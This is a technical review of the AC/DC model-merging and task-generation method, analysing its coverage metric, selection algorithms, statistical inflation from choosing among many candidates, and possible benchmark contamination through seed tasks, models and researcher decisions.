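The researchers attribute the lower coverage mainly to the smaller archive. They may be right, but that archive was also written by a different scientist model, and each scientist model had only one run. Selecting models on a random 555 tasks from the original archive would give some idea of how much the number of tasks matters. Still, it is encouraging that an archive half the size, written by a different model, led to task forces that were nearly as good.

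Lu and colleagues saw larger effects on the tasks themselves. When GPT-4o wrote tasks for itself, 1,330 passed the novelty filter and formed 25 clusters. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the scientist model and GPT-4o still attempted the tasks, 2,873 passed and formed 46 clusters, and the tasks were more abstract and interdisciplinary. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models together. In AC/DC, this would make the choice of candidates depend less on the tendencies and errors of a single model.

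### Merging and mutating the models

On the model side, each new candidate begins as a merge of two parents. A task vector $\tau$ is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model:

$$\tau = \theta - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

The child adds a mixture of its parents' task vectors to the base model:

$$\theta_{\text{child}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,\tau_1 + \frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1+\omega_2}\,\tau_2.$$

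The program draws $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ at random from a normal distribution and divides each by their sum, so the two shares add up to 1. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in one parent and 0.8 in the other, and the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The child's weight is then 1.0 + 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 1.25.

Merging alone explores only a small space of models, because the same shares apply to every weight. Every descendant of three seed models is a mixture of the same three task vectors, with shares that add up to 1, so two numbers are enough to describe it, however many generations of merging came before. All the descendants lie on the plane through the three seed models.

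Models on that plane can still differ in useful ways, because a model's abilities do not change in proportion to its weights. In the Qwen2 run, Dai and colleagues found 153 archive tasks that at least one of the three fittest merged models solved and all three seed models failed, and 23 tasks where the reverse was true. With DeepSeek models, the corresponding counts were 100 and 149. Both comparisons are biased towards the merged models, because the researchers picked these three for their scores on the same tasks.

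Mutation lets the search leave the plane. A weight matrix $W$ can be written as $U\Sigma V^{T}$, its singular value decomposition. This splits the matrix's effect into separate directions, and the singular values on the diagonal of $\Sigma$ give the strength of each. AC/DC adds random noise to the first 256 of these values and puts the matrix back together:

$$W' = U\,\bigl(\Sigma + \mathrm{diag}(w_1,\dots,w_{256},0,\dots,0)\bigr)\,V^{T}.$$

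The mutation keeps the directions fixed and changes only their strengths. Adding noise to each weight separately would make the search vary millions of numbers, most of which have little useful effect. CycleQD used a similar mutation but applied it to the task vectors instead of the merged model's full weights.

Without mutation, coverage fell by 1.2 points for both task force sizes. Mixing the three seed models therefore accounted for most of what AC/DC achieved, and mutation added a little.

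### Deciding which models survive

Some merges damage a model so badly that it repeats itself or produces strings of symbols. AC/DC's gibberish filter uses a judge to check a new model's answers to three random tasks for coherence, not correctness. Without this filter, coverage fell by 2.4 points with three models and 0.9 with eight. Dai and colleagues also found that runs with many rejected models in the first few generations usually ended badly, as happened with Llama 3.

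AC/DC fills the 16 places from the remaining models using Dominated Novelty Search (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025), a method designed to find solutions that are both good and different from each other. If it simply kept the models with the highest fitness, the share of tasks that a model solves, they might all solve the same tasks.

Earlier methods of this kind often divide the possible behaviours into a grid and keep the best solution in each cell. AC/DC describes a model's behaviour by its skill vector, a list of ones and zeros that records which tasks the model solved. With 250 tasks, a grid would need $2^{250}$ cells, and its dimensions would change whenever the scientist model added new tasks. Dominated Novelty Search works without a grid by comparing each solution only with fitter ones and scoring it by how much it differs from the nearest of them.

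In AC/DC's version, the difference between model $i$ and a fitter model $j$ is the weighted percentage of tasks that $i$ solves and $j$ does not:

$$s_{ij} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_t w_t\, v_{it}\,(1-v_{jt})}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Here $v_{it}$ is 1 if model $i$ solved task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_t$ is the share of the current models that failed the task. A model's novelty score is the average of its three lowest values of $s_{ij}$, or of all of them if it has fewer than three fitter rivals. A model with no fitter rival gets a score of 999, which guarantees it a place.

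The following example has three models and six tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | |

The weights add up to 3. Model A is the fittest and scores 999. Model B solves no task that A fails, so it scores 0. Model C solves one task that A fails, which gives (2/3) ÷ 3, or 22.2%. It solves two tasks that B fails, which gives 1 ÷ 3, or 33.3%. Its novelty score is the average of the two percentages, 27.8.

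If there are two places, A and C are kept, although B solves more tasks than C. Together A and C cover five of the six tasks, while A and B would cover only four. Counting only the tasks that the weaker model solves is important because an ordinary distance between skill vectors would also count the tasks it fails. A model that solved nothing could then look valuable because it differed so much from the others.

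Selecting by fitness alone lowered coverage by 2.5 points with three models and 1.2 with eight, so the rule helped. But it also makes faulty scoring code more harmful. If C had passed task 5 only through a loophole, the loophole would have added more to its score against A than its real skill did. A single task matters much less among 250 than among six, but the weights are still higher for tasks that few models pass, and some of those will have faulty scoring code.

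The researchers also removed all four components at once, selecting by fitness alone with no mutation and neither filter. With eight models, coverage fell 7.0 points to 62.0%, although the drops from removing each component separately add up to only 3.6 points. Mutation and Dominated Novelty Search may each be able to keep the population varied when the other is missing. In support of this, going from three models to eight added 8.2 points with the full method and at least 8.1 points with just one of novelty search or mutation removed, but only 3.5 points with all four components removed.

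With three models, however, removing everything reduced performance by only 2.4 points, about the same as removing the gibberish filter alone. Some of these differences may be noise, because when Dai and colleagues repeated AC/DC on Qwen2.5 models, the standard deviation between runs averaged 0.6 points per benchmark for three models and 1.8 for eight. Their significance tests resample the benchmarks, not the runs, so they don't test whether a second run would give the same ordering. The drop with eight models is large enough to be convincing, but the novelty filter's half-point effect is too small.

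### Other ways of generating tasks

A developer could build the selection set in other ways, and the best choice depends partly on what the tasks are for. Lu and colleagues wanted to find a model's surprising failures as well as its strengths, so their method keeps tasks that the model consistently fails, while AC/DC removes tasks that no model solves. A wrong answer key is a bigger problem for their purpose, because it can be mistaken for a discovery about the model.

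People checked the tasks and the scoring, and considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgments, with an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The automatic judge was slightly too lenient, and agreement was weaker on tasks that people found very difficult.

A judge that scores every candidate equally generously does little harm to the choice between models, but if it scores answers in a certain style more generously, the search will select for that style. AC/DC runs some risk of this because its judge belongs to the same Qwen family as most of the models it grades. If AC/DC's judge is also less reliable on very difficult tasks, that would matter too, because Dominated Novelty Search gives those tasks the most weight.

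Lu and colleagues describe several generators that each cover a single field. One produces programming challenges, and another produces difficult mathematics problems from existing datasets under human supervision. Supervision helps to catch wrong answers, but it limits how many tasks a developer can afford, whereas Lu and colleagues' automatic method cost about 10 cents per task. Starting from existing datasets also makes the new tasks less independent of public benchmarks.

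*AutoBencher* (2024) counts a new dataset as novel if it ranks models differently from other datasets, whereas AC/DC relies on the task's description and a judge's opinion. AutoBencher's measure is closer to what a developer needs, because two tasks can look different and still favour the same models. Its datasets were 22% more difficult and widened the accuracy gaps between existing models by 1% on average. People checked that the questions and answers were correct.

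AC/DC could use a similar measure within its own archive, by checking whether a new task separates the current models differently than the old tasks do. Using AutoBencher's measure with public datasets would be riskier, because models' benchmark scores would influence the selection set.

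## Choosing an ensemble by coverage

At the end of a run, the selection step picks a task force of three or eight models from a pool of about 80 candidates. In the instructions for Sakana AI's code, this step begins by testing every saved model on the whole archive, because models saved early in the search had not attempted the tasks written later. The example command allows 1,024 tokens per answer, twice the limit during the search, so models that lost points earlier for long answers may regain them. The results give each model a skill vector that covers every task in the archive.

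In symbols, the coverage of a set $S$ of models on $T$ tasks, as Dai and colleagues define it, is

$$C(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\,\max_{i\in S} v_{it}.$$

As in the novelty score, $v_{it}$ is 1 if model $i$ solved task $t$ and 0 otherwise, so a task counts once no matter how many models in the set solve it. A model solves a benchmark question if its answer matches the known one.

Suppose there are six tasks. Model A solves tasks 1 to 4, model B solves 1, 2, 3 and 5, and model C solves only 5 and 6. A and B are the two fittest models, with four tasks each. They overlap on three tasks, so together they cover five, while A and C cover all six. Dai and colleagues found that sets chosen for archive coverage also did better on public benchmarks than the fittest models or a random set.

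### Greedy selection

The surest way to find the set of models with the highest coverage is to try every set. There are 82,160 ways to choose three models from 80, and about 29 billion ways to choose eight. Computers combine strings of ones and zeros quickly enough to try all 29 billion in hours at most, but there are about 27 million billion sets of sixteen.

Greedy selection avoids this by adding one model at a time. It picks the model that solves the most tasks, crosses those tasks off, and repeats with the remaining tasks until the set is full. Choosing eight models from 80 this way means examining only 80 + 79 + ... + 73 = 612 sets.

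In the six-task example, A and B tie for first place. If the procedure starts with A, C would add two tasks and B only one, so it picks C and finds the best pair. If it starts with B, A would add only task 4 and C only task 6, so it ends with five tasks either way.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. Suppose the best set of $N$ models covers 900 tasks and the greedy set so far covers 500. The models in the best set must together solve at least 400 tasks that the greedy set lacks, so at least one of them solves $400/N$ or more of these. Greedy selection adds the model that solves the most new tasks, so it also gains at least $400/N$. Each step therefore removes at least $1/N$ of the remaining shortfall, and after $N$ steps the shortfall is at most $(1-1/N)^N$ of the best coverage. This limit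 is 25% for two models and 34% for eight, and it approaches $1/e$, about 37%, as $N$ grows.

A guarantee of 66% for eight models is little use to a developer who cares about a difference of two points. Greedy sets usually come much closer than that to the best set, and for three models a developer can check every set. Dai and colleagues aim to maximise the number of archive tasks solved but don't name a search algorithm, and according to the code's instructions, the selection method is set in a configuration file. The choice of algorithm probably matters little. An exhaustive search might find a set that solves a few more of the 1,000 tasks, but such a small difference is weak evidence that the set would also do better on new ones.

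### Extra attempts and lucky guesses

Adding a model can never lower coverage, even if the model answers at random. The same is true of repeated attempts by one model. If it has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

which, as *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes, never falls as $k$ grows. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time has a 94% chance of doing so at least once in eight attempts. AC/DC's control baseline, one general model sampled as many times as the task force has members, allows for this by giving both sides the same number of attempts.

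A single batch of $k$ answers gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends drawing a larger number $n$, counting the $c$ correct ones and working out how often a random $k$ of them would include a success:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If two of eight answers are correct, three chosen at random from the eight will include at least one correct answer 64% of the time. A developer could use the control's eight samples this way to get a steadier estimate of its coverage with three attempts.

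Guessing is a bigger problem on multiple-choice tests. One guess at a four-option question succeeds 25% of the time, but at least one of three independent guesses succeeds 58% of the time, and at least one of eight 90%. Four models that each always picked a different letter would cover every question, regardless of its content.

Equal numbers of attempts don't fully solve this. When a single model can't work out the answer, it may make the same guess eight times, which still covers only 25% of such questions. Eight different models are more likely to spread their guesses over the options. A varied task force could therefore beat the control even if its models have no more knowledge.

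*Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the same inflation on medical questions with a fixed set of answers, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list. Its stricter measure, Reliable Pass@k, adds a threshold based on entropy, which is high when answers are spread evenly over the options, as in pure guessing. A threshold like this suits one model answering repeatedly, but applied to a task force, it could also throw out questions that one specialist gets right while the other models disagree. Those are the questions for which a developer wants a varied set of models.

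Dai and colleagues instead removed the answer options from four benchmarks: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, the graduate-level science test GPQA and the reasoning collection BBH. A language model first filtered out questions that make no sense without their options, such as those beginning "Which of the following". The models under test then answered the remaining questions in their own words, and a judge model compared each answer with the correct one.

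This makes a lucky guess much less likely on most questions, but the new tests contain fewer questions than the originals, so their scores are not comparable with published ones. Dai and colleagues also limited answers to 256 tokens, compared with 2,048 on the mathematics and programming benchmarks, to test recall rather than long reasoning and to save judging time. On the open-ended GPQA, Qwen2.5-72B scored 0% and Qwen3-235B 0.3%, while task forces of eight much smaller models from the same families covered 11.4% and 17.5%. The large models probably reached the token limit before answering, since they are unlikely to have known almost nothing about science.

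Judging also introduces errors that coverage magnifies. If a judge wrongly accepts 2% of incorrect answers, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept at least one of eight incorrect answers 15% of the time. Removing the options also doesn't help with questions that have only two possible answers, such as the yes-or-no questions in BBH, because eight independent coin flips would cover 99.6% of them.

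### How much of the coverage could be luck

The lucky winner among 80 equal models had only 79 rivals, whereas a task force of eight has about 29 billion, so luck could inflate its archive coverage further. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, puts an upper limit on the inflation. For one set of models chosen in advance and tested on $n$ independent tasks, the probability that measured coverage exceeds true coverage by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. True coverage here means the average over an endless supply of tasks written in the same way. For $M$ possible sets, the probability that any of them exceeds its true coverage by that much is at most $M$ times as large. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ gives

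$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 tasks and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 3.9 points for a single set chosen in advance, 8.5 points for the best three of 80 models and 11.6 points for the best eight. Choosing among the 29 billion possible sets of eight only triples the limit for a single set, because the limit depends on $M$ through its logarithm.

The real inflation is probably much smaller. The calculation gives each of the 29 billion sets its own chance of being lucky, but every set of eight differs by only one model from 576 others, which have almost the same coverage. The models also share ancestors and tend to fail the same tasks. In addition, Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no result can have, which occurs at 50% coverage. At 90%, the standard error over 1,000 tasks is only 0.95 points, and a normal approximation limits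 the best set's expected inflation to about 6.6 points, before any allowance for overlap.

Other features of AC/DC make the limit too low. Hoeffding's inequality requires independent tasks, but the scientist model writes each new task from a parent and three other examples. If the archive consisted of 100 families of ten near-identical tasks, it would contain only about as much information as 100 independent tasks, and the limit for eight models would rise from 11.6 to 37 points. The novelty filter makes the real archive more varied than that, but nobody has measured its effective size for this purpose.

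The calculation also assumes that the 80 candidates existed before anyone drew the tasks. During its search, AC/DC had already used many of the same tasks to choose which models survived, and had used the models' results to help choose which tasks to keep. The final choice of eight therefore followed many other selections on overlapping material, which the count of 29 billion sets does not include.

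Measuring the inflation would be more informative than refining the limit. A developer could divide the archive into families of related tasks, choose the task force using half of the families, and compute its coverage on the second half. This would miss any inflation from the search itself, unless the search had also excluded the second half.

### Ensemble selection from model libraries

Machine-learning researchers encountered this kind of overfitting long before anyone merged language models. *Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, published in 2004 by Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, describes how to build an ensemble, a group of models that work together, from a library of thousands of models trained with different learning algorithms and settings. The method starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the model that most improves the ensemble's performance on a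 selection set. The researchers tested it on seven problems with ten measures of performance.

Their ensembles averaged the predictions of their members, so a bad addition could make the combined prediction worse. As the library grows, the ensemble's score on the selection set keeps rising because there are more combinations to choose from, but its score on new data may peak and then fall. That fall is a warning sign of overfitting, but it can't happen with coverage, because adding a model never lowers coverage, even on new tasks. An overfitted task force will only cover fewer new tasks than another set of the same size would have.

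Caruana and colleagues used three remedies. They let the procedure add the same model more than once, so it could give a good model more weight when adding any new one would make the ensemble worse. They also started from a small group of the best individual models instead of an empty ensemble, which left fewer decisions to the search. Finally, they repeated the selection many times on random subsets of the library and averaged the resulting ensembles, so a model that looked good only in one lucky combination had little influence.

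Adding a model a second time doesn't increase coverage if it gives the same answer each time. The second remedy would be easy to apply here, for example by reserving two of the eight places for the fittest models. Repeated selection may be the most useful remedy. A developer with a fixed number of places can't average the results, but could repeat the selection on random parts of the pool or archive and keep the models chosen most often.

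Repeating the selection on different samples of the tasks is most useful for filling the last places in the task force. Suppose seven models already cover 900 of 1,000 tasks. If one candidate for the eighth place solves ten of the remaining 100 and another solves eight, the choice depends on a difference of two tasks. Those 100 tasks are also more likely than average to have faulty scoring code, since all seven models failed them. Repeated selection would show whether the first candidate wins consistently or only when those two tasks are present. It would not catch a fault that many tasks share.

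A 2006 follow-up by Caruana, Munson and Niculescu-Mizil examined how much data the selection needs and whether removing weak models from the library first helps. The two questions are connected because a smaller library has fewer combinations that could score well by chance. Cutting AC/DC's pool from 80 models to 40 before the final choice would reduce the number of possible sets of eight from 29 billion to about 77 million.

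### Recognising the right answer

Caruana and colleagues scored the ensemble's combined prediction, which is what a user would receive. Coverage counts a question as solved if any of the eight answers is correct, even if nobody can tell which one. That is reasonable for a programming task with a complete set of tests, because a program can run all eight solutions and keep one that passes. For most other questions, a person or program has to choose an answer without knowing which is correct.

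In the six-task example, the better pair depends on how well the selector chooses. A and C cover all six tasks but never solve the same one, so the selector always has one right and one wrong answer. A and B both solve tasks 1 to 3, where the selector can't go wrong, and only one of them solves each of tasks 4 and 5. If the selector picks the right answer with probability $q$ when only one is right, A and C will yield $6q$ correct final answers on average, and A and B will yield $3 + 2q$. With a coin flip, that is 3 for A and C and 4 for A and B. The pair with the higher coverage is better only if $q$ is above 0.75.

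Dai and colleagues tested this with best-of-N selection. On multiple-choice questions, a judge model compared the answers in pairs and advanced the winners until one remained. On mathematics problems, the judge chose from all the answers at once. In both cases, it received only the final answers, not the reasoning. For programming, a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of answers, rated each full solution, and the highest-rated one was selected. The table gives the task forces' lead in percentage points, averaged over eight benchmarks. The larger model, from the same family, answered each question only once.

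| Model family | Lead over control, three answers | Lead over control, eight answers | Lead over larger model, eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | +2.3 | +0.3 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Qwen3 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek | +4.5 | +7.9 | +4.9 |
| Llama 3 | −2.4 | −2.7 | −4.2 |

The average lead over the control is about 1 point for both sizes, but it depends on the DeepSeek family. Without DeepSeek, the averages are +0.1 points with three answers and −0.7 with eight. Three of the ten comparisons with the control are negative, and four more are leads of half a point or less. Dai and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvements as consistent and take them as evidence that the coverage gains were not statistical artefacts.

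The published averages understate how well best-of-N did relative to coverage, because only the best-of-N average includes Llama 3. Across the four families included in both averages, the average lead over the control with three answers was 2.4 points in coverage and 1.8 in best-of-N. With eight answers, it was 2.0 points in both.

The advantage was much smaller against single answers from stronger models. Task forces of eight models, averaged across the four families, were 3.0 points ahead of GPT-4o in coverage but 7.2 points behind it in best-of-N. Part of this change comes from the tests, because the researchers measured coverage on the open-ended versions of four benchmarks and best-of-N on the multiple-choice originals.

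Both measures used the same mathematics and programming benchmarks, so results on these show more clearly how much the selection step lowers the score. The scores are averages over GSM8K, Minerva, HumanEval and MBPP, with eight answers for the control and the task force and one for the larger model.

| Model family | Coverage, control | Coverage, AC/DC | Best-of-N, control | Best-of-N, AC/DC | Larger model |
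|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3 | 91.5 | 92.9 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek | 63.2 | 77.8 | 52.4 | 64.6 | 61.1 |

Selection reduced the task forces' coverage by 7 to 13 points. All three Qwen task forces ended up behind their controls, including the Qwen3 one, which had started ahead. This is likely because a model sampled eight times often gives the right answer several times, whereas in a varied set a single model may be right and the other seven wrong. DeepSeek's task force kept most of its lead, probably because its general model is weak at mathematics and programming and the merged models had inherited those skills from specialists.

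The compute needed to run the selector also matters. In Sakana AI's instructions, the judge uses the same port as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so it was probably that model, which is also the larger model in the Qwen2.5 comparison. On the standard MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 84.7% when it answered the questions itself, while best-of-N selection from the Qwen2.5 task force's eight answers scored 79.4%. A developer who has to run a 72-billion-parameter judge might get better results by using it to answer the questions directly.

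Coverage is still useful for estimating what a better selector could achieve. Developers could also choose the task force by its best-of-N score on the archive, as Caruana and colleagues chose ensembles by their combined predictions. Greedy selection would then take about half a million judge decisions if the judge were given all the answers at once. The result would depend on the judge's preferences, but developers would at least be optimising what users receive.

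### Coverage as a diagnostic and as an objective

Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning disagree about whether to optimise pass@k, the coverage of k attempts by one model. Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, argues that pass@k is useful as a diagnostic but unsuitable as a training objective. A model whose pass@k is much higher than its pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, can reach correct answers but doesn't produce them reliably.

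The argument follows from the gradient, the direction in which training changes a model's weights. For a question that the model solves with probability $p$,

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

Training on pass@k therefore pushes the model in the same direction on each question as training on single attempts, but with a different strength. For $k = 8$, the multiplier is about 7.5 when $p$ is 1%, but 0.06 when $p$ is 50%, so training almost stops improving the model on questions it still gets wrong half the time. When $p$ is close to zero, the model rarely produces a correct answer to learn from, so a large multiplier doesn't help.

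*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* adds that the agreement in direction holds for each question but not necessarily for the average over all questions. Because pass@k gives more weight to hard questions, training on it can make single attempts worse overall. However, in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), training on pass@k kept raising pass@k and also improved single attempts.

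Choosing among finished models involves no gradients, so Yu's proof doesn't apply to AC/DC's final step, but that step has a similar weakness. Once one member of the task force solves a task, a second member that solves it adds nothing to coverage, even though a second correct answer would make the right one easier to recognise. A developer could instead count a task as 0.5 if one model solves it and 1 if two do. A and B would then score 4 and A and C would score 3, the same order that a coin-flip selector would produce.

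## Keeping benchmark information out of the selection

AC/DC's final step uses only the archive results, but benchmark information may have influenced the many choices that people and models made earlier. That information could have entered as benchmark questions or similar material, or through decisions by people who had seen the benchmark scores.

### Tracing the seed tasks

AC/DC starts from four hand-picked seed tasks, and at least two of them come from benchmarks that Dai and colleagues later used to grade the task forces. One is to work out how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, which is word for word the first problem in GSM8K's training set. Another is to write a Python function that finds the first repeated character in a string. MBPP's training set has the same exercise with the same three test cases.

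The third seed is a multiple-choice question in the style of the US bar exam, about a homeowner, a contractor and a fallen tree. MMLU's professional-law section uses questions of this type. MMLU also includes about 2,000 extra law questions for training, and the seed is probably one of them.

The last seed, about the length of a circular queue, is harder to trace. Dai and colleagues treat the repeated-character task as the only seed that requires writing code, so the queue task is probably a short-answer question. That would fit MMLU's computer-science sections, but circular queues are also a standard textbook topic.

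Seeds taken from training sets do not reveal the answers to test questions, and benchmark creators publish training sets for developers to use. But the seeds steer the archive towards the kinds of question in the benchmarks. The scientist model reads a seed and either writes a related task or tries to write a completely new one, and all later tasks descend from this first batch. Dai and colleagues suspect that the early archive leaned towards mathematics, because a task force from generation 5 did better on the Minerva mathematics test than the final task force.

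A task force's GSM8K score can still be free of selection luck, but GSM8K is hard to call unfamiliar because one of its problems helped seed the archive. Writing four new seed tasks, which takes a person a few hours, would have avoided this.

### What the models already knew

The scientist model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is another possible source of benchmark content. It was trained on a large amount of web text, where copies of benchmark questions are common, and the researchers prompt it to design tasks that assess a new language model. MMLU and GSM8K are among the best-known such tasks. The novelty filter would not catch a copied benchmark question, because it compares each new task only with tasks already in the archive.

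One task from the Qwen2.5 run is to find the probability that two balls drawn from a box of 5 red, 3 blue and 2 green balls are both red, given that at least one is. Many textbooks have a version of this problem with different numbers. Nobody can tell from the task alone whether the scientist model adapted a benchmark question or wrote a standard exercise.

The seed models bring in benchmark-related training more directly. The name of one Qwen3 seed indicates one pass of training on MATH, the collection that supplies the Minerva test questions. DeepSeek trained its mathematics model partly on worked solutions to GSM8K and MATH training problems. This is normal practice, but merged models can inherit the resulting skill, while the control baseline, the general seed model alone, cannot. Contamination in a specialist would therefore help only the task force, while contamination in the general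 model would help both the task force and the baseline.

AC/DC also seems to use the scientist model as the judge both for selection and for grading benchmark answers. Sakana AI's instructions list it as the default judge of the control's answers to the open-ended benchmarks, so it presumably judged the task forces' answers too. The selection and grading prompts share a list of qualities to consider, including helpfulness, depth and level of detail. If the judge is biased towards a certain style, that bias would affect the selection and also raise the winners' benchmark scores. The effect is probably small, because the judge is given the correct answer when it grades a benchmark. Using a judge from a different model family would reduce it further.

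### Decisions by people who have seen the scores

Benchmark information can also enter through the researchers. Suppose a team tries ten versions of a method, each with a different prompt or setting. None of the versions uses any benchmark questions, but the team runs the benchmarks after trying each one and publishes the best result. If all ten are equally good and their average scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the published score will be about 1.5 points too high. This is the same mistake the developer with 80 equal models made, except that a person did the selecting instead of a program.

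*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks* (2026) describes DiscoGen, a system with two levels. At the inner level, a learning algorithm trains a model on a dataset, and the system evaluates the model on that dataset's test set. At the outer level, an AI agent tries to improve the algorithm. Because the agent uses the test results as feedback, those test sets become selection sets. DiscoGen therefore keeps another group of datasets hidden from the agent for the final evaluation.

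In AC/DC, the researchers worked at the outer level and could see the benchmarks. By default, users who follow Sakana AI's instructions run the benchmarks on every saved model before running the script that picks the task force and calculates its coverage. They can instead list the chosen models first and test only those. Dai and colleagues don't say which scores they used to tune their prompts and settings.

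### The run without the code seed

An experiment on the seed tasks gives the clearest sign that such choices matter. Dai and colleagues ran AC/DC on Qwen2.5 models with all four seeds and again without the repeated-character task. The table gives the coverage of the resulting eight-model task forces and of the control. The four-seed scores are averages over two runs.

| Benchmark | All four seeds | Without the code seed | Control |
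|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (open-ended) | 67.80 | 73.31 | 69.35 |
| MMLU-Pro (open-ended) | 66.30 | 69.63 | 67.95 |
| GPQA (open-ended) | 7.72 | 11.41 | 12.42 |
| BBH (open-ended) | 88.40 | 90.29 | 89.29 |
| GSM8K | 95.64 | 96.44 | 95.53 |
| Minerva (short answers) | 56.33 | 53.84 | 39.84 |
| HumanEval (short answers) | 93.29 | 90.24 | 92.68 |
| Average | 67.93 | 69.31 | 66.72 |

Dropping the code seed raised MMLU coverage by 5.5 points and lowered HumanEval coverage by 3. With three models, dropping the seed raised MMLU coverage by 5.8 points and barely changed HumanEval coverage.

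For both task force sizes, the scores from the run without the code seed match the paper's Qwen2.5 results in the short-answer tests on all seven benchmarks. They also match the headline Qwen2.5 results on the five benchmarks that had the same scores in both settings. The headline task force therefore almost certainly came from that run, although Dai and colleagues say the search started from all four seeds.

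This choice affects the comparison with the control. On the first five benchmarks in the table, the headline task force leads the control by 1.3 points on average, but the four-seed task forces trail it by 1.7. Adding Minerva and HumanEval puts the four-seed task forces 1.2 points ahead, though only because of Minerva. The control did badly on Minerva because of the short answer limit. With the longer limit, it covered 88.6% of the questions.

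Dai and colleagues don't say when or why they left out the code seed. The public repository doesn't show this either, because it contains only two saved versions. If they compared the benchmark results and then put the better run in the main table, the benchmarks were part of the selection set.

The amount luck could have added to the score depends on how much results vary between runs. Across two runs on Qwen2.5 with eight models, the standard deviation for MMLU was about 1.5 points. If the code seed made no difference and the researchers reported the best of three runs, their MMLU score would be about 1.3 points too high on average. The observed gap of 5.5 points is much larger, so the seed probably had an effect. However, two runs give a very poor estimate of the spread, and a t-test gives a p-value of roughly 0.2.

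The explanation may also be innocent. The researchers may have planned the main run with three seeds and added the fourth later out of curiosity. Or they may have noticed that the code seed was filling the archive with programming tasks, which they could see without running a benchmark. The change also did not improve results everywhere, so a team that cared most about programming would have kept the seed.

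### Choosing which models to merge

Benchmark information could also have influenced the choice of seed models. For Qwen2.5, Dai and colleagues also tried merging Qwen's official general, programming and mathematics models. They describe the results as very poor, and their main experiments use specialists from other developers instead. They acknowledge that success can depend on testing which combinations of seed models merge well.

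They later tried to predict this from the weights alone. For each trio of seed models, they measured the distance between every pair and divided the shortest distance by the longest. A ratio near 0 means two of the models are much closer to each other than to the third, while a ratio near 1 means all three are about equally far apart.

| Seed models | Similarity ratio | Merging result |
|---|---|---|
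| Qwen2 | 0.047 | Good |
| Qwen2.5, as used in the main results | 0.097 | Good |
| DeepSeek | 0.642 | Best |
| Llama 3 | 0.786 | Poor |
| Qwen2.5, official models | 0.834 | Poor |

Dai and colleagues associate ratios below 0.1 with success and ratios above 0.7 with failure, which leaves DeepSeek as an exception. A single cut-off at 0.7 would classify all five correctly, but it is easy to find a rule that fits five known results. To test it, a developer would have to set the cut-off in advance and apply it to new model families before merging them.

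Developers could use a rule like this to reject seed models without looking at benchmarks. They could also use the researchers' other warning sign, a large number of gibberish models in the first few generations. The researchers used benchmark information if they gave up on the official Qwen2.5 models because of low MMLU scores, but not if they did so because the merged models wrote nonsense.

Llama 3 went through the whole process, but its results are in an appendix and aren't included in the main coverage averages. Its task forces trailed the control by 2.6 points with three models and by 4.1 with eight. Including Llama 3 would cut AC/DC's average lead over the control from 2.4 to 1.4 points for three models and from 2.0 to 0.8 for eight.

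Dai and colleagues published these scores and discussed Llama 3 as a limitation, so readers can redo the calculation. A developer could also have stopped the Llama 3 run early, without looking at any benchmarks, because many of its models produced gibberish. Excluding the run for that would be reasonable, but the averages would then describe only model families that merge well.

The Qwen2 results are some evidence against heavy tuning on the benchmarks. Dai and colleagues ran most of their additional experiments on Qwen2, so this is the family whose lead repeated adjustments would most likely have inflated. But with three models, the Qwen2 task forces covered 0.5 points less than the control, and with eight models they covered 1.0 points less.

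### A protocol for a cleaner test

A developer could close most of these routes with little effort. The first step is to record where every seed task, seed model and prompt example came from, who chose it and when. For a task taken from a benchmark, the record should show whether it belongs to the training or the test portion. The developer can then replace the task or stop presenting that benchmark as unrelated to the archive.

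The next step is to search the archive for near-copies of benchmark questions. A search for long runs of identical words would find the Natalia problem, but not a version in which Maria sells 60 ribbons. Embeddings can find such paraphrases. Dai and colleagues already used embeddings in their human study to show reviewers the three most similar benchmark questions for each sampled task. Extending this comparison to all 1,000 tasks would take little computing, and a person could then read the closest pairs.

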